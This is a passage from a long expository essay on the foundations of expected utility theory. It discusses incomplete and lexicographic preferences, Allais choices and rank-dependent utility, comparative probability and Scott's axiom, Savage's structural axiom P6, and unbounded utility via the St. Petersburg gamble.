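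A slightly stronger VNM-style axiom requires that if p ≻ q, a small enough chance of any r leaves the preference intact, even if the agent can't compare r with q. An agent who satisfies this axiom, independence and continuity in the limit, and who has at least one strict preference, must have complete preferences. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved the same result for finitely many outcomes. Someone who drops completeness and then strengthens the continuity axioms can therefore reintroduce completeness by accident.

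Infinitely many outcomes cause another difficulty, even if every gamble is finite. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, consider Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom, a weaker requirement about limits. If we can list the members of X in a sequence, every agent who satisfies transitivity, independence and this axiom has a set U of utility functions that represents them. If X is too large to list, as with all real-numbered sums of money, some agents who satisfy the same axioms have no such set.

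### Should preferences be complete?

Aumann thought completeness the most questionable of the axioms, because it is hard to accept even as an ideal. Someone may have no view about how to trade income against interest, and the other axioms give them no reason to invent one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. They mentioned that a theory without it would lead to a many-dimensional utility, but they never worked out that theory.

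The main opposing argument concerns gambles such as an even chance of law or music. This gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, so the graduate prefers it to teaching. Yet the graduate will end up with either law or music, and prefers neither to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) objects that people receive outcomes, not gambles. Its axiom of Negative Dominance states that if p ≻ q, then some possible outcome of p must be better than some possible outcome of q. Complete preferences that respect ordinary dominance always satisfy this axiom. But if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the axiom conflicts with independence.

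This gives us a reason to doubt one of three things. Lederman gives up independence and constructs a consistent theory that combines incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance with a weaker independence axiom. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) instead uses Negative Dominance and a principle about what is good for individuals to argue that preferences should be complete. It concedes that people committed to incompleteness will most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they think of the agent as undecided between several complete rankings. The graduate is easy to understand in this way, because both of the rankings under consideration put the coin toss above teaching, though for different reasons.

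I find that reply persuasive in the graduate's case, but it rules out a view of choice under incomplete preferences that several prominent defenders of such preferences hold.

### Without continuity: a list of numbers

The earlier agent who puts survival first violates only one VNM axiom, continuity. Two utility functions describe this agent too, but one takes priority over the other.

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
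|---|---|---|
| Survive with $100 | 1 | 1 |
| Survive with nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Die | 0 | 0 |

The agent compares the expected values of u₁ first and uses those of u₂ only to break ties, an ordering economists call lexicographic. Certain survival with no money has expected values (1, 0). A 99.9% chance of surviving with $100, and death otherwise, has (0.999, 0.999). The agent prefers the first option because its expected value of u₁ is higher.

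No single utility function represents this agent's preferences by expected utility. Suppose one did, and set the utility of surviving with $100 to 1 and that of death to 0. The agent ranks surviving with nothing strictly between them, so that outcome has a utility m below 1. Choose a probability a between m and 1. A gamble that offers survival with $100 with probability a, and death otherwise, has an expected utility of a, which is more than m. The agent would have to prefer this gamble to certain survival with nothing, even though it adds a risk of death.

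No real-valued score can rank these gambles, even if it isn't an expected value. For each survival chance s between 0 and 1, consider two gambles with that chance, one that gives survivors $100 and one that gives them nothing. The first must score higher, so there is a gap between the two scores, and the gap contains a fraction. Gambles with a greater survival chance all score higher than both, so the gaps for different values of s never overlap, and each contains a different fraction. There would then have to be a different fraction for every number between 0 and 1, which is impossible because we can list all the fractions in a sequence but can't do the same for all the numbers between 0 and 1.

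Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that completeness, transitivity and independence are enough for a representation by lists of this kind. Hausner's lists may be infinitely long, but finite ones suffice if X is finite, according to Nakamura (2000, *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*). *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler, more direct derivation.

For a finite X, we can find the list from the cone of improving directions. Without continuity, the cone may lack part of its boundary, but all the improvements still lie on or to one side of some flat surface. That surface gives u₁. Every direction strictly to that side is an improvement. Directions along the surface tie on u₁, so we repeat the argument among them to find u₂. Each step reduces the dimension by one, so the process ends. With three outcomes, two functions are always enough.

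An expected utility agent has a list with one entry, and restoring continuity leaves exactly these agents. We can remove any constant functions from the start of the list, so that u₁ varies. Suppose p and q tie on u₁ but a later function makes p better. If some r is lower on u₁, then p ≻ q ≻ r, and mixing any chance of r into p makes it worse than q, which violates continuity. If no gamble is lower, some r is higher on u₁, so r ≻ p ≻ q, and mixing any chance of r into q makes it better than p, which also violates continuity. An agent who satisfies continuity must therefore be indifferent between gambles that tie on u₁, so u₁ alone represents them.

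Agents of this kind don't need to care about life and death. Nakamura describes one who prefers the gamble with the higher average payout or, if the averages are equal, the one with the smaller variance. The functions x and −x² represent this agent, because among gambles with the same average, a smaller variance means a smaller average square. The agent prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers an even chance of $100.02 or nothing to the $50, because its average is one cent higher and no difference in variance can offset that.

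The case for dropping continuity is that some values may have absolute priority over others, and preferences that rank them this way can be consistent. But hardly anyone lives that way, which is a reason to keep the axiom. People cross busy roads to collect much less than $100. An agent who gave survival absolute priority would refuse, and would hardly ever use u₂, because two real courses of action almost never carry exactly the same risk of death.

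*Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) shows that transitive preferences that satisfy independence still have a representation without completeness and continuity. It combines the two previous representations by replacing the set of utility functions that must all agree with a collection of lexicographic rankings that must all agree.

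### Without independence: the Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that have troubled expected utility theory ever since. In the first, the options are

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, they are

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
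- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C. No utility function allows this. Write u(0), u(1m) and u(5m) for the three utilities. If A is better than B, then

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

If D is better than C, then

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

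The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are. The preferences violate the independence axiom. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into C and D. Independence therefore requires an agent who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

### Rank-dependent utility

John Quiggin proposed in 1982 that people transform probabilities as well as money. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the natural way to do this, replacing each probability p(x) in the expected utility formula with a weight w(p(x)), is questionable. Suppose w(0.99) = 0.93 and w(0.01) = 0.01, with utilities of 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million. A gamble with a 99% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of $5 million would then be worth 0.93 + 0.012 = 0.942. Because the weights add up to only 0.94,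 this is less than the value of $1 million for certain, even though the gamble never pays less and sometimes pays more.

Quiggin's solution is to transform the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Let w be a continuous, increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. List the outcomes of a gamble from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The weight of outcome xᵢ is

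πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁),

with π₁ = w(p₁), and the value of the gamble is π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ). The weights always add up to w(1) = 1. In the problem case, $5 million gets a weight of 0.01 and $1 million gets the remaining 0.99, so the gamble is worth 1.002, and the agent correctly prefers it.

Let u(0) = 0, u(1m) = 1 and u(5m) = 1.2, with w(0.10) = 0.10, w(0.11) = 0.105 and w(0.99) = 0.93. In gamble B, the weight on winning $1 million is 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83, and the weight on winning nothing is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

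| Gamble | Weight on $5 million | Weight on $1 million | Weight on nothing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The agent chooses A and D, as many people do. An expected utility agent with the same u would choose B and D, since B would be worth 1.01.

Moving from A to B, or from C to D, improves the prize in 10% of cases, which is worth 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 in both. It also lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. That point has a weight of 0.07 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.005 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

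These weights make the arithmetic easy, but more realistic ones give the same preferences. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, reports that estimated weights are higher than small probabilities and lower than large ones, with the crossover at about one third. One form he derives from axioms is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.65 and the same utilities, A has a value of 1 and B 0.987, while D has a value of 0.215 and C 0.188.

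Quiggin's derivation of his formula from axioms was not quite correct. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994), named after Quiggin's term for the theory, shows that a minor modification of the axioms gives a correct theorem. Rank-dependent agents satisfy a limited form of independence. If two gambles share an outcome that has the same rank in both, replacing it in both with another outcome that keeps that rank doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Allais's replacement doesn't meet this condition, because it moves an 89% chance from the middle of B to the bottom.

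If w(p) = p, each weight πᵢ equals the probability pᵢ and the formula gives expected utility, so every expected utility agent is rank-dependent. Every rank-dependent agent satisfies completeness and transitivity, because it ranks gambles by real numbers, and continuity, because a small change in probabilities changes a gamble's value only slightly. Independence is the only other VNM axiom, so by the theorem, adding it leaves only expected utility agents.

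Independence also forces w to be a straight line if the agent strictly ranks at least three outcomes. For three such outcomes, let s be the chance of the best and t the chance of at least the middle one. The rate at which the agent will trade s against t depends on the slopes of w at s and t. An expected utility agent has the same rate everywhere, so a smooth w must have a constant slope. With only two outcomes, any increasing w gives the same ranking, so the agent maximises expected utility even if w is curved.

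One reason to drop independence is that people violate it, and another is that they may be right to. Someone who turns down B may care about certainty, which is not part of any single outcome. The usual objection is that such agents can't stick to their plans. Suppose the agent with Prelec's weights faces the second choice in two stages. The first stage is a draw that leaves them with nothing 89% of the time. Otherwise they receive $1 million if they chose C, or a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $5 million if they chose D. Before the draw, they choose D. But if they get through it, the ticket is worth about 0.805 × 1.2 = 0.97, so they would now rather have the $1 million. Defenders of these preferences can answer that a sensible agent remembers the risk already taken and carries out the original plan.

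### Betweenness

Independence can also be weakened to betweenness, on which Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel (1986) based theories of their own. If p ≻ q, every mixture of the two must be worse than p and better than q, and if p ∼ q, every mixture must be as good as both. Sets of equally good gambles are still flat, as in expected utility, but they need not be parallel. In one version of Chew's theory, each outcome has a positive weight g(x) as well as a utility, and a gamble is worth Σ p(x)g(x)u(x) divided by Σ p(x)g(x). With the same utilities as before, g(0) = 3 and a weight of 1 for the other two sums, A beats B by 1 to 0.990, and D beats C by 0.043 to 0.040. If all the weights are equal, they cancel out and leave expected utility. Restoring independence again leaves only expected utility agents. Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, prove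 that the link between completeness and the two kinds of continuity also holds with betweenness in place of independence. Chew and Epstein (1989) note that betweenness and rank-dependent theories have only expected utility in common, so a rank-dependent agent who also satisfies betweenness is representable, even though betweenness alone is weaker than independence.

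## Do the axioms always pick out exactly the representable agents?

On the finite gambles, an agent is representable if and only if it satisfies the four VNM axioms, so any agent that dropping an axiom lets in is unrepresentable. Other well-known lists of axioms match the representable agents less closely, and the kind of mismatch determines which agents an added axiom removes.

Each of the four VNM axioms is necessary, meaning that every representable agent satisfies it, and only representable agents satisfy all four. Any fifth axiom that excludes an agent who satisfies these four therefore excludes a representable agent, as the axiom of constant risk attitude did.

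A list of axioms can also be too weak, so that every representable agent satisfies it but some unrepresentable agents do too. Adding an axiom may then exclude only unrepresentable agents, as outcome dominance did on the countable gambles. Or a list can be too strong, so that everyone who satisfies it is representable but some representable agents don't satisfy it. Such a list must contain a structural axiom, which theorists assume because it makes the domain rich enough for the proof, but which some representable agents violate. Dropping a structural axiom can therefore admit more representable agents.

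Both mismatches arise when we try to derive not only an agent's utilities but also their probabilities, which the VNM theorem takes as given.

### Five states that fit no probability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed to start from comparisons of likelihood. Take a finite set of states, exactly one of which will turn out to be the actual one, and call any set of states an event. The agent ranks all the events by how likely they seem. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, list de Finetti's five axioms:

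1. The event that contains every state is more likely than the empty event, which cannot happen.
2. Every event is at least as likely as the empty event.
3. Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other.
4. "At least as likely as" is transitive.
5. If C has no state in common with A or B, then A is at least as likely as B if and only if "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

An ordering of events is representable if we can give the states probabilities that rank all the events exactly as the ordering does. Every representable ordering satisfies the five axioms. The fifth, additivity, holds because including C adds the same probability to both sides of the comparison.

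De Finetti conjectured that the converse also holds. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, traces the conjecture to de Finetti's 1949 reply to George Polya, who thought numbers should play little part in models of belief. If de Finetti had been right, his axioms would have picked out exactly the representable orderings.

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an ordering of the events on five states. It includes these four comparisons, where p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that we would like to find:

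| Less likely event | More likely event | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | p₄ < p₁ + p₃ |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄ |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄ |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅ |

In each of the first two columns, states 1, 3 and 4 occur twice and states 2 and 5 occur once. Adding the four inequalities therefore gives

2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅ < 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅,

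which no numbers satisfy.

This refutes the conjecture only if the four comparisons belong to a complete ordering of all 32 events that obeys de Finetti's axioms. We can build one by giving states 1 to 5 the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 and ranking events by total weight. The two events in each row of the table then tie, at 7, 9, 12 and 14. The 32 events form nine tied pairs, each of which is either a row of the table or a row with the same states added to both sides. We break each tie in the same direction as the corresponding row.

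The resulting ordering satisfies additivity, because the order of two events depends only on the states they don't share. It is also transitive, because no three events have the same total weight, so breaking a tie only orders two neighbours and cannot create a cycle. The other three axioms also hold. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives an ordering with all four comparisons reversed, which fits no probabilities either, and reports that such orderings need at least five states.

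We can still represent the ordering approximately by dividing the weights by their sum, 28. The resulting probabilities never contradict the ordering, but they treat some strictly ranked events as equally likely. With six states, some orderings lack even this approximate fit, and Slinko reports that a computer search found 5,202 of them.

### Scott's axiom

De Finetti's list is too weak, but adding an axiom that removes only the unrepresentable orderings could repair it. Dana Scott stated such an axiom in 1964, a simpler algebraic form of a condition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had found.

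Scott's axiom applies to two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, in which events may be repeated and every state occurs in as many of the A's as of the B's. If each Bᵢ is at least as likely as Aᵢ, the axiom requires Aᵢ and Bᵢ to be equally likely for every i. The five-state ordering violates the axiom because the two columns contain each state equally often, but every comparison is strict.

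Scott's axiom is necessary for representability. If every state occurs equally often in both lists, the probabilities of the A's have the same sum as those of the B's, so a Bᵢ can have a higher probability than its partner only if some other Bⱼ has a lower one.

Scott's axiom can also replace two of de Finetti's axioms, transitivity and additivity. For transitivity, suppose A is at most as likely as B, and B is at most as likely as C, but C is less likely than A. The lists A, B, C and B, C, A contain the same states equally often, so Scott's axiom implies that the events in each pair are equally likely, which contradicts the last assumption. Additivity follows in the same way from lists of two, if we pair A with B and "B or C" with "A or C".

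Scott's theorem states that an ordering is representable if and only if it satisfies his axiom and the first three of de Finetti's. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that the proof relies on general results about linear inequalities. Each comparison of two events is an inequality in the unknown probabilities. A finite system of such inequalities has a solution unless we can add some of them, perhaps using one several times, and reach a contradiction like the one above. Scott's axiom rules out every such contradiction.

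The axiom picks out exactly the representable orderings, but it is an infinite list of conditions, one for each length m. For any fixed number of states, we need to check only finitely many conditions, though Slinko reports that no finite selection works for every number of states. With five states, four comparisons are always enough to show that an ordering is unrepresentable, and with six states, five are enough. Peter Fishburn conjectured that the required number of different comparisons is always at most one less than the number of states, but a later counterexample with seven states needs seven.

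It is also harder to see why a rational person should obey the axiom. Snow observes that Scott gave no reason to count how often each state occurs, and uses a bet to supply one. Suppose that for each of the table's four rows, the agent picks the event on which they would like to win $1. The agent with the five-state ordering picks {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}, and expects these to do better than the four rejected events. But both collections pay $2 if the actual state is 1, 3 or 4, and $1 if it is 2 or 5.

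This agent doesn't lose money, so the argument is milder than the usual "Dutch book", in which a bettor accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose. Snow claims only that the agent's beliefs served them badly in this task, not that the beliefs were irrational.

### Savage's states and acts

Leonard Savage took a different approach in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to every state. For instance, carrying an umbrella leaves the agent dry but encumbered in states where it rains, and merely encumbered in the others. The agent ranks acts without being given any probabilities. If they would rather win $100 if A happens than if B happens, we infer that they think A is more likely.

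Savage's first five axioms, P1 to P5, require roughly the following:

- Preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- States in which two acts have the same outcome don't affect the choice between them.
- The ranking of outcomes is the same whichever event occurs.
- The event on which the agent prefers to bet doesn't depend on the prize.
- Some outcome is better than some other.

P1 to P5 are too weak for the same reason as de Finetti's axioms. If the only outcomes are $100 and nothing, every act is a bet on an event. An agent who ranks these bets by the five-state ordering satisfies P1 to P5 but does not maximise expected utility for any probabilities.

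Suppose an agent prefers act f to act g. Savage's sixth axiom, P6, requires that for any outcome x, however good or terrible, we can divide the states into finitely many events so that the agent still prefers f if we change either act to yield x throughout any one of these events. If x is death, for example, each event must be unlikely enough that the risk of dying in it doesn't reverse a preference for $100 over nothing.

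Any agent who satisfies P1 to P6 has exactly one probability measure, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, that together rank all acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. (A seventh axiom, P7, deals with acts that have infinitely many.)

P6 excludes the agent with the five-state ordering, but it also excludes some agents who maximise expected utility. Consider an agent who faces only two states, heads and tails, thinks them equally likely, and gives $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. This agent prefers "$100 if heads" to "nothing either way". The states can only be divided into heads and tails or left undivided. If they are divided, changing the second act to pay $100 on tails gives both acts an expected utility of 0.5, and the preference disappears. If they are left undivided, the change applies to both states, and the second act pays $100 for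 certain. So no division does what P6 requires.

The same argument works for any single state with a positive probability, so P6 rules out every agent who faces only finitely many states. The next table compares three agents who bet for $100 or nothing. The third bets on where a spinner will stop and considers every point on the dial equally likely.

| Agent | Representable | P1 to P5 | Scott's axiom | P6 |
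|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state ordering | No | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Two equally likely states | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Spinner | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Adding Scott's axiom to P1 to P5 excludes the first of these agents, while adding P6 instead excludes the first two. The agent with two states is still representable, but it no longer meets the conditions of the theorem.

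### Why accept a structural axiom?

P6 makes Scott's infinite list unnecessary. When states can be divided as finely as P6 requires, additivity and the other simple conditions are enough for probabilities to exist. Conder and Slinko (2004) contrast Savage's positive result with the negative one for five or more states and conclude that comparative probability is a broader concept than probability.

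Fine division also lets us measure the probabilities. Suppose each state specifies, among other things, the results of ten tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair. The tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely. If the agent finds rain tomorrow more likely than any 300 of them taken together but less likely than any 301, the probability of rain lies between 300/1,024 and 301/1,024, or about 0.293 and 0.294. As the number of tosses grows, the range narrows toward a single number.

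Without such tosses, the number may not be unique. An agent who compares only "rain" with "no rain", and finds rain less likely, can be represented by any probability of rain below one half. Scott's axiom guarantees that at least one set of probabilities fits, but not that only one does. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for existence of a unique measure* classifies the known axioms by whether they guarantee existence alone or uniqueness too. The conditions of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, and of Scott, are necessary and sufficient for a probability measure to exist on finitely many states. R. Duncan Luce's 1967 conditions guarantee a unique measure but are not necessary, even though his structural axiom is weaker than Savage's.

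Another response is to enrich the domain. Sarin and Wakker (1996), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, describe how Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann did this in 1963 by adding a roulette wheel with known probabilities. There can then be as few as two states. We measure the agent's probability of heads by finding the chance p at which the agent is indifferent between winning $100 on heads and winning $100 with probability p on the wheel. For the agent with two equally likely states, p is 0.5.

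Sarin and Wakker simplify this approach. They prove that, on a domain that contains the roulette gambles and enough bets on events, an agent satisfies their six axioms if and only if the agent maximises expected utility. This result covers only agents who also rank the roulette gambles. The VNM theorem also depends on a rich domain, one that includes a gamble for every probability from 0 to 1.

### Structural axioms in arguments about rationality

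Savage's theorem can replace the VNM theorem in the argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility, but only if each of his axioms is a requirement of rationality. Critics object that P6 is not, because whether an agent can satisfy it depends on how many states there are. The agent who faces only heads and tails has made no mistake, and could not satisfy P6 by reasoning more carefully.

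Savage's defenders can reply that such an agent could always imagine a coin tossed many times alongside the events they care about. De Finetti had used an unlimited supply of equally likely auxiliary propositions in earlier work, and knew they could rescue his conjecture. Snow doubts that he would have welcomed imaginary coins, because he wanted probability to rest only on a person's own judgments, and coins introduce the sort of "objective" chance he distrusted.

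We can avoid part of the difficulty by requiring only that the agent's ranking could be extended to include the coin tosses without breaking the other axioms. The agent with two equally likely states meets this requirement, but the agent with the five-state ordering doesn't, because any probabilities that fitted the larger ranking would also fit the ranking of the original 32 events, and none do. The requirement excludes no representable ordering, so it is a necessary axiom. But it is still unclear why someone should care about comparisons that they have never made and may never need.

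Some theorists reject infinite sets. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* argues that this idealisation has no "firm foundation" until someone shows that utilities and probabilities can be measured in practice. It offers a model with finitely many outcomes, but adds the structural assumption that these outcomes are equally spaced in utility. The agent from the worked example, with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for $0, $50 and $100, violates this assumption. Removing one structural axiom may therefore require adding another that excludes different agents.

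### What are axiomatisations for?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, define an axiomatisation as a theorem that relates a decision rule to conditions on data that are, at least presumably, observable. They call such theorems equivalence results and give von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's as examples. Savage's theorem is an equivalence if we compare his axioms with expected utility on finely divisible states, but not if we compare them with expected utility in general, as the agent with two states shows.

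Gilboa and colleagues distinguish three uses of axioms, including one in the philosophy of science and one in advice about decisions. For philosophers of science, axioms tie terms such as "utility" to observable choices and show how data could refute a theory. In advice, axioms can persuade people to adopt a rule. For example, someone who finds it strange to maximise a function when feelings are at stake may readily accept that preferences should be transitive.

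It is harder to explain why axioms are useful for describing behaviour. If the axioms and the rule are equivalent, they fit the data equally well. When 78% of people make choices consistent with maximising utility, the same 78% make choices consistent with the axioms. Gilboa and colleagues answer that axioms are "powerful rhetorical devices", meaning honest ways to persuade, and that economists need them when data cannot settle the matter. This can happen when a theory is too new to have a record, when every available theory has failed some test, or when the situations of interest are impossible to test.

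Expected utility was once such a new theory, and around 1950 Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz saw no special merit in it. Arguments from the axioms, many of them in Savage's letters, changed their minds before anyone could know how well the theory would work in economics.

If axioms persuade in this way, a logically weaker axiom need not be more convincing. Gilboa and colleagues imagine restricting independence to gambles whose prizes are all prime numbers of dollars. The restricted axiom is the safer assumption, because every agent who satisfies independence also satisfies it. But the restriction makes a reader suspect that independence has failed for other gambles, and gives no reason to trust it for primes. A restriction to gambles without small probabilities is more convincing, because experiments have shown that people have trouble with small probabilities.

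Even when the axioms hold and the probabilities are unique, those probabilities may not match the agent's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues cite an example of Aumann's about a man whose wife may die. Suppose he thinks her death and survival equally likely, but any difference in money would matter to him only a third as much if she died. Her death then counts for a third as much as her survival when he chooses between bets, so Savage's method assigns it a probability of one quarter. His choices satisfy all the axioms, but asking him would reveal that he thinks the probability is one half.

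## What happens when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes?

When gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, the VNM axioms are too weak to guarantee an expected utility representation. Every agent with such a representation still satisfies them, and so do some agents without one. An extra axiom can exclude the agents without one, but it also excludes every agent whose utility is unbounded.

An agent can rank infinite gambles in any way if the four axioms apply only to finite ones. If the axioms apply to infinite gambles too, then by Herstein and Milnor's theorem some affine function V represents the agent's ranking of all gambles, but V need not be an expected utility.

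### An agent who values a spinner at more than its best prize

Suppose the outcomes are all sums from $0 to $1, including fractions of a cent. The agent ranks every gamble over them, including continuous ones such as a spinner that can stop anywhere on its dial and pays the corresponding fraction of a dollar. In general, a gamble may place some of its probability on single sums and spread the rest continuously, so that no single sum receives any of it. Let c(p) be the probability that p spreads continuously. The agent ranks gambles by

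V(p) = average payout of p in dollars + c(p).

The average payout of a mixture of two gambles is the weighted average of their average payouts, and the same is true of c(p), the probability that a gamble p spreads continuously. V is therefore affine, and the agent satisfies all four axioms. For a finite gamble, c(p) is 0, so V is the average payout. For the spinner, c(p) is 1, so V is 0.50 + 1 = 1.50. The agent therefore prefers the spinner to $1 for certain, although the spinner can never pay more than $1.

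No utility function represents this agent on all gambles. The ranking of finite gambles fixes u($x) = x, apart from scale and zero point, and with that function the spinner is worth only 50 cents. As Spinu and Wakker (2012) explain in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, the values of the sure outcomes determine V for every finite gamble. But no infinite gamble is a finite mixture of sure outcomes, so V can in principle differ from expected utility on infinite gambles.

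The earlier agent who was indifferent between all outcomes but preferred an infinite gamble g to every one of them had the same defect, but we had no formula for that agent's V. The spinner agent has a simple formula because the domain includes continuous gambles. c(p) is 0 for every countable gamble, so the spinner agent is representable until we add the continuous ones.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

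Lin's ticket, which paid $2, $4, $8 and so on, came from the St. Petersburg game, named after the academy that published Daniel Bernoulli's discussion of it in 1738. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows like its logarithm, which gives the ticket a modest value. But larger prizes bring the problem back. If an agent's utility is the logarithm of their final wealth, then ending up with about $7, $55, $2,981 or $8.9 million gives them utility 2, 4, 8 or 16. A coin game whose prizes bring the agent to these levels of wealth, and so on, has infinite expected utility. We can construct such a game whenever utility has no upper limit.

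Suppose an agent satisfies the VNM axioms on all countable gambles and assigns utility u(xₙ) = 2ⁿ to outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …. Let G be the gamble that yields xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. We want to find V(G).

V is affine, so we can separate the prizes from G one at a time. G is a half-and-half mixture of x₁ and a gamble R₁ over the remaining prizes, which yields x₂ with probability 1/2, x₃ with probability 1/4 and so on. Hence V(G) = ½ × 2 + ½V(R₁) = 1 + ½V(R₁). Each further prize also contributes 1, and after N of them we have

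V(G) = N + V(R_N)/2ᴺ,

where R_N is the gamble over the prizes that are left.

The VNM axioms alone allow this. For example, V(G) could be 0 if the values of R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄, … were −2, −8, −24, −64, …. That would be a strange way to value gambles in which every prize has positive utility, but Fishburn proves that such agents exist. In his example, outcome n has utility n for every positive whole number n, and the agent gives some infinite gambles a value of 0.

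If the agent also satisfies outcome dominance, R_N must be at least as good as x₁, because every prize in it is. So V(R_N) is at least 2, and V(G) is greater than N. This holds for every N, but no real number is greater than every whole number. An agent who satisfies outcome dominance and the VNM axioms on the countable gambles therefore can't have such a sequence of outcomes. The proof is the same if each u(xₙ) is at least 2ⁿ, so utility must have an upper limit. The same argument with ever worse outcomes shows that it must also have a lower limit.

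### Why V must be an expected utility

Outcome dominance also settles how the remaining agents rank infinite gambles. Take any countable gamble p with outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. If we separate the first N outcomes, the rest form a gamble R_N, which we reach with some probability r_N. Then

V(p) = p(x₁)u(x₁) + … + p(x_N)u(x_N) + r_N V(R_N).

As N grows, r_N shrinks towards 0. If the values V(R_N) all stay between two fixed numbers, the last term also shrinks towards 0, so V(p) is the expected utility of p.

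If there is a best and a worst outcome, outcome dominance gives the two numbers immediately, because R_N can't be better than the best outcome or worse than the worst. But some agents with bounded utility have no best outcome, such as the earlier agent with u($x) = 2 − 2/2^(x/100), who can receive any sum from $0 up. If the prizes in R_N have no upper limit, no sum is at least as good as all of them, so outcome dominance doesn't directly put an upper limit on V(R_N).

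We can show that V has an upper limit on all countable gambles by applying the St. Petersburg construction again, this time with gambles as the prizes. If V had no upper limit, there would be gambles q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on with values of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let Q yield q₁ with probability 1/2, q₂ with probability 1/4 and so on. Separating the first N of these gambles shows that V(Q) is at least N plus 1/2ᴺ times the value of the rest. The agent can never receive less than $0, so by outcome dominance the rest is at least as good as $0, which has utility 0. V(Q) would then have to be at least as great as every whole number, which is impossible. Outcome dominance also gives V a lower limit.

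If there is no worst outcome either, we can choose any outcome w and split every gamble into two parts, one with the outcomes at least as good as w and the other with the outcomes worse than w. The first part is at least as good as w, so the construction gives an upper limit on V for such gambles. The second part is no better than w, so the same construction gives a lower limit. Every gamble is a mixture of two such parts, so V is bounded.

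For the agent whose utility has an upper limit of 2, the first ten prizes of Lin's ticket contribute about 0.099 to the expected utility. The rest have a total probability of 1/1,024, so they can add at most 0.002. The total is about 0.101, so the ticket is worth about as much to this agent as $7.50.

Fishburn handles continuous gambles by separating ranges of outcomes, since the outcomes can't be separated one at a time. We can divide the spinner's payouts into four ranges, each 25 cents wide. By outcome dominance, the part of the gamble that pays between 25 and 50 cents is worth between 25 and 50 cents, and likewise for the other parts. For an agent with u($x) = x, the spinner must then be worth between 37.5 and 62.5 cents. With a hundred ranges, it must be worth between 49.5 and 50.5 cents, and narrowing the ranges further shows that it must be worth exactly 50 cents. Outcome dominance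 therefore excludes the agent who valued the spinner at $1.50.

### One axiom with two effects

Each agent who satisfies the VNM axioms on the countable gambles has some utility function u for the finite ones. If there are infinitely many outcomes, many affine functions V match the expected value of u on the finite gambles but rank the infinite gambles differently. Outcome dominance rules out every V except the expected value of u if u is bounded, and rules out every V if u is unbounded.

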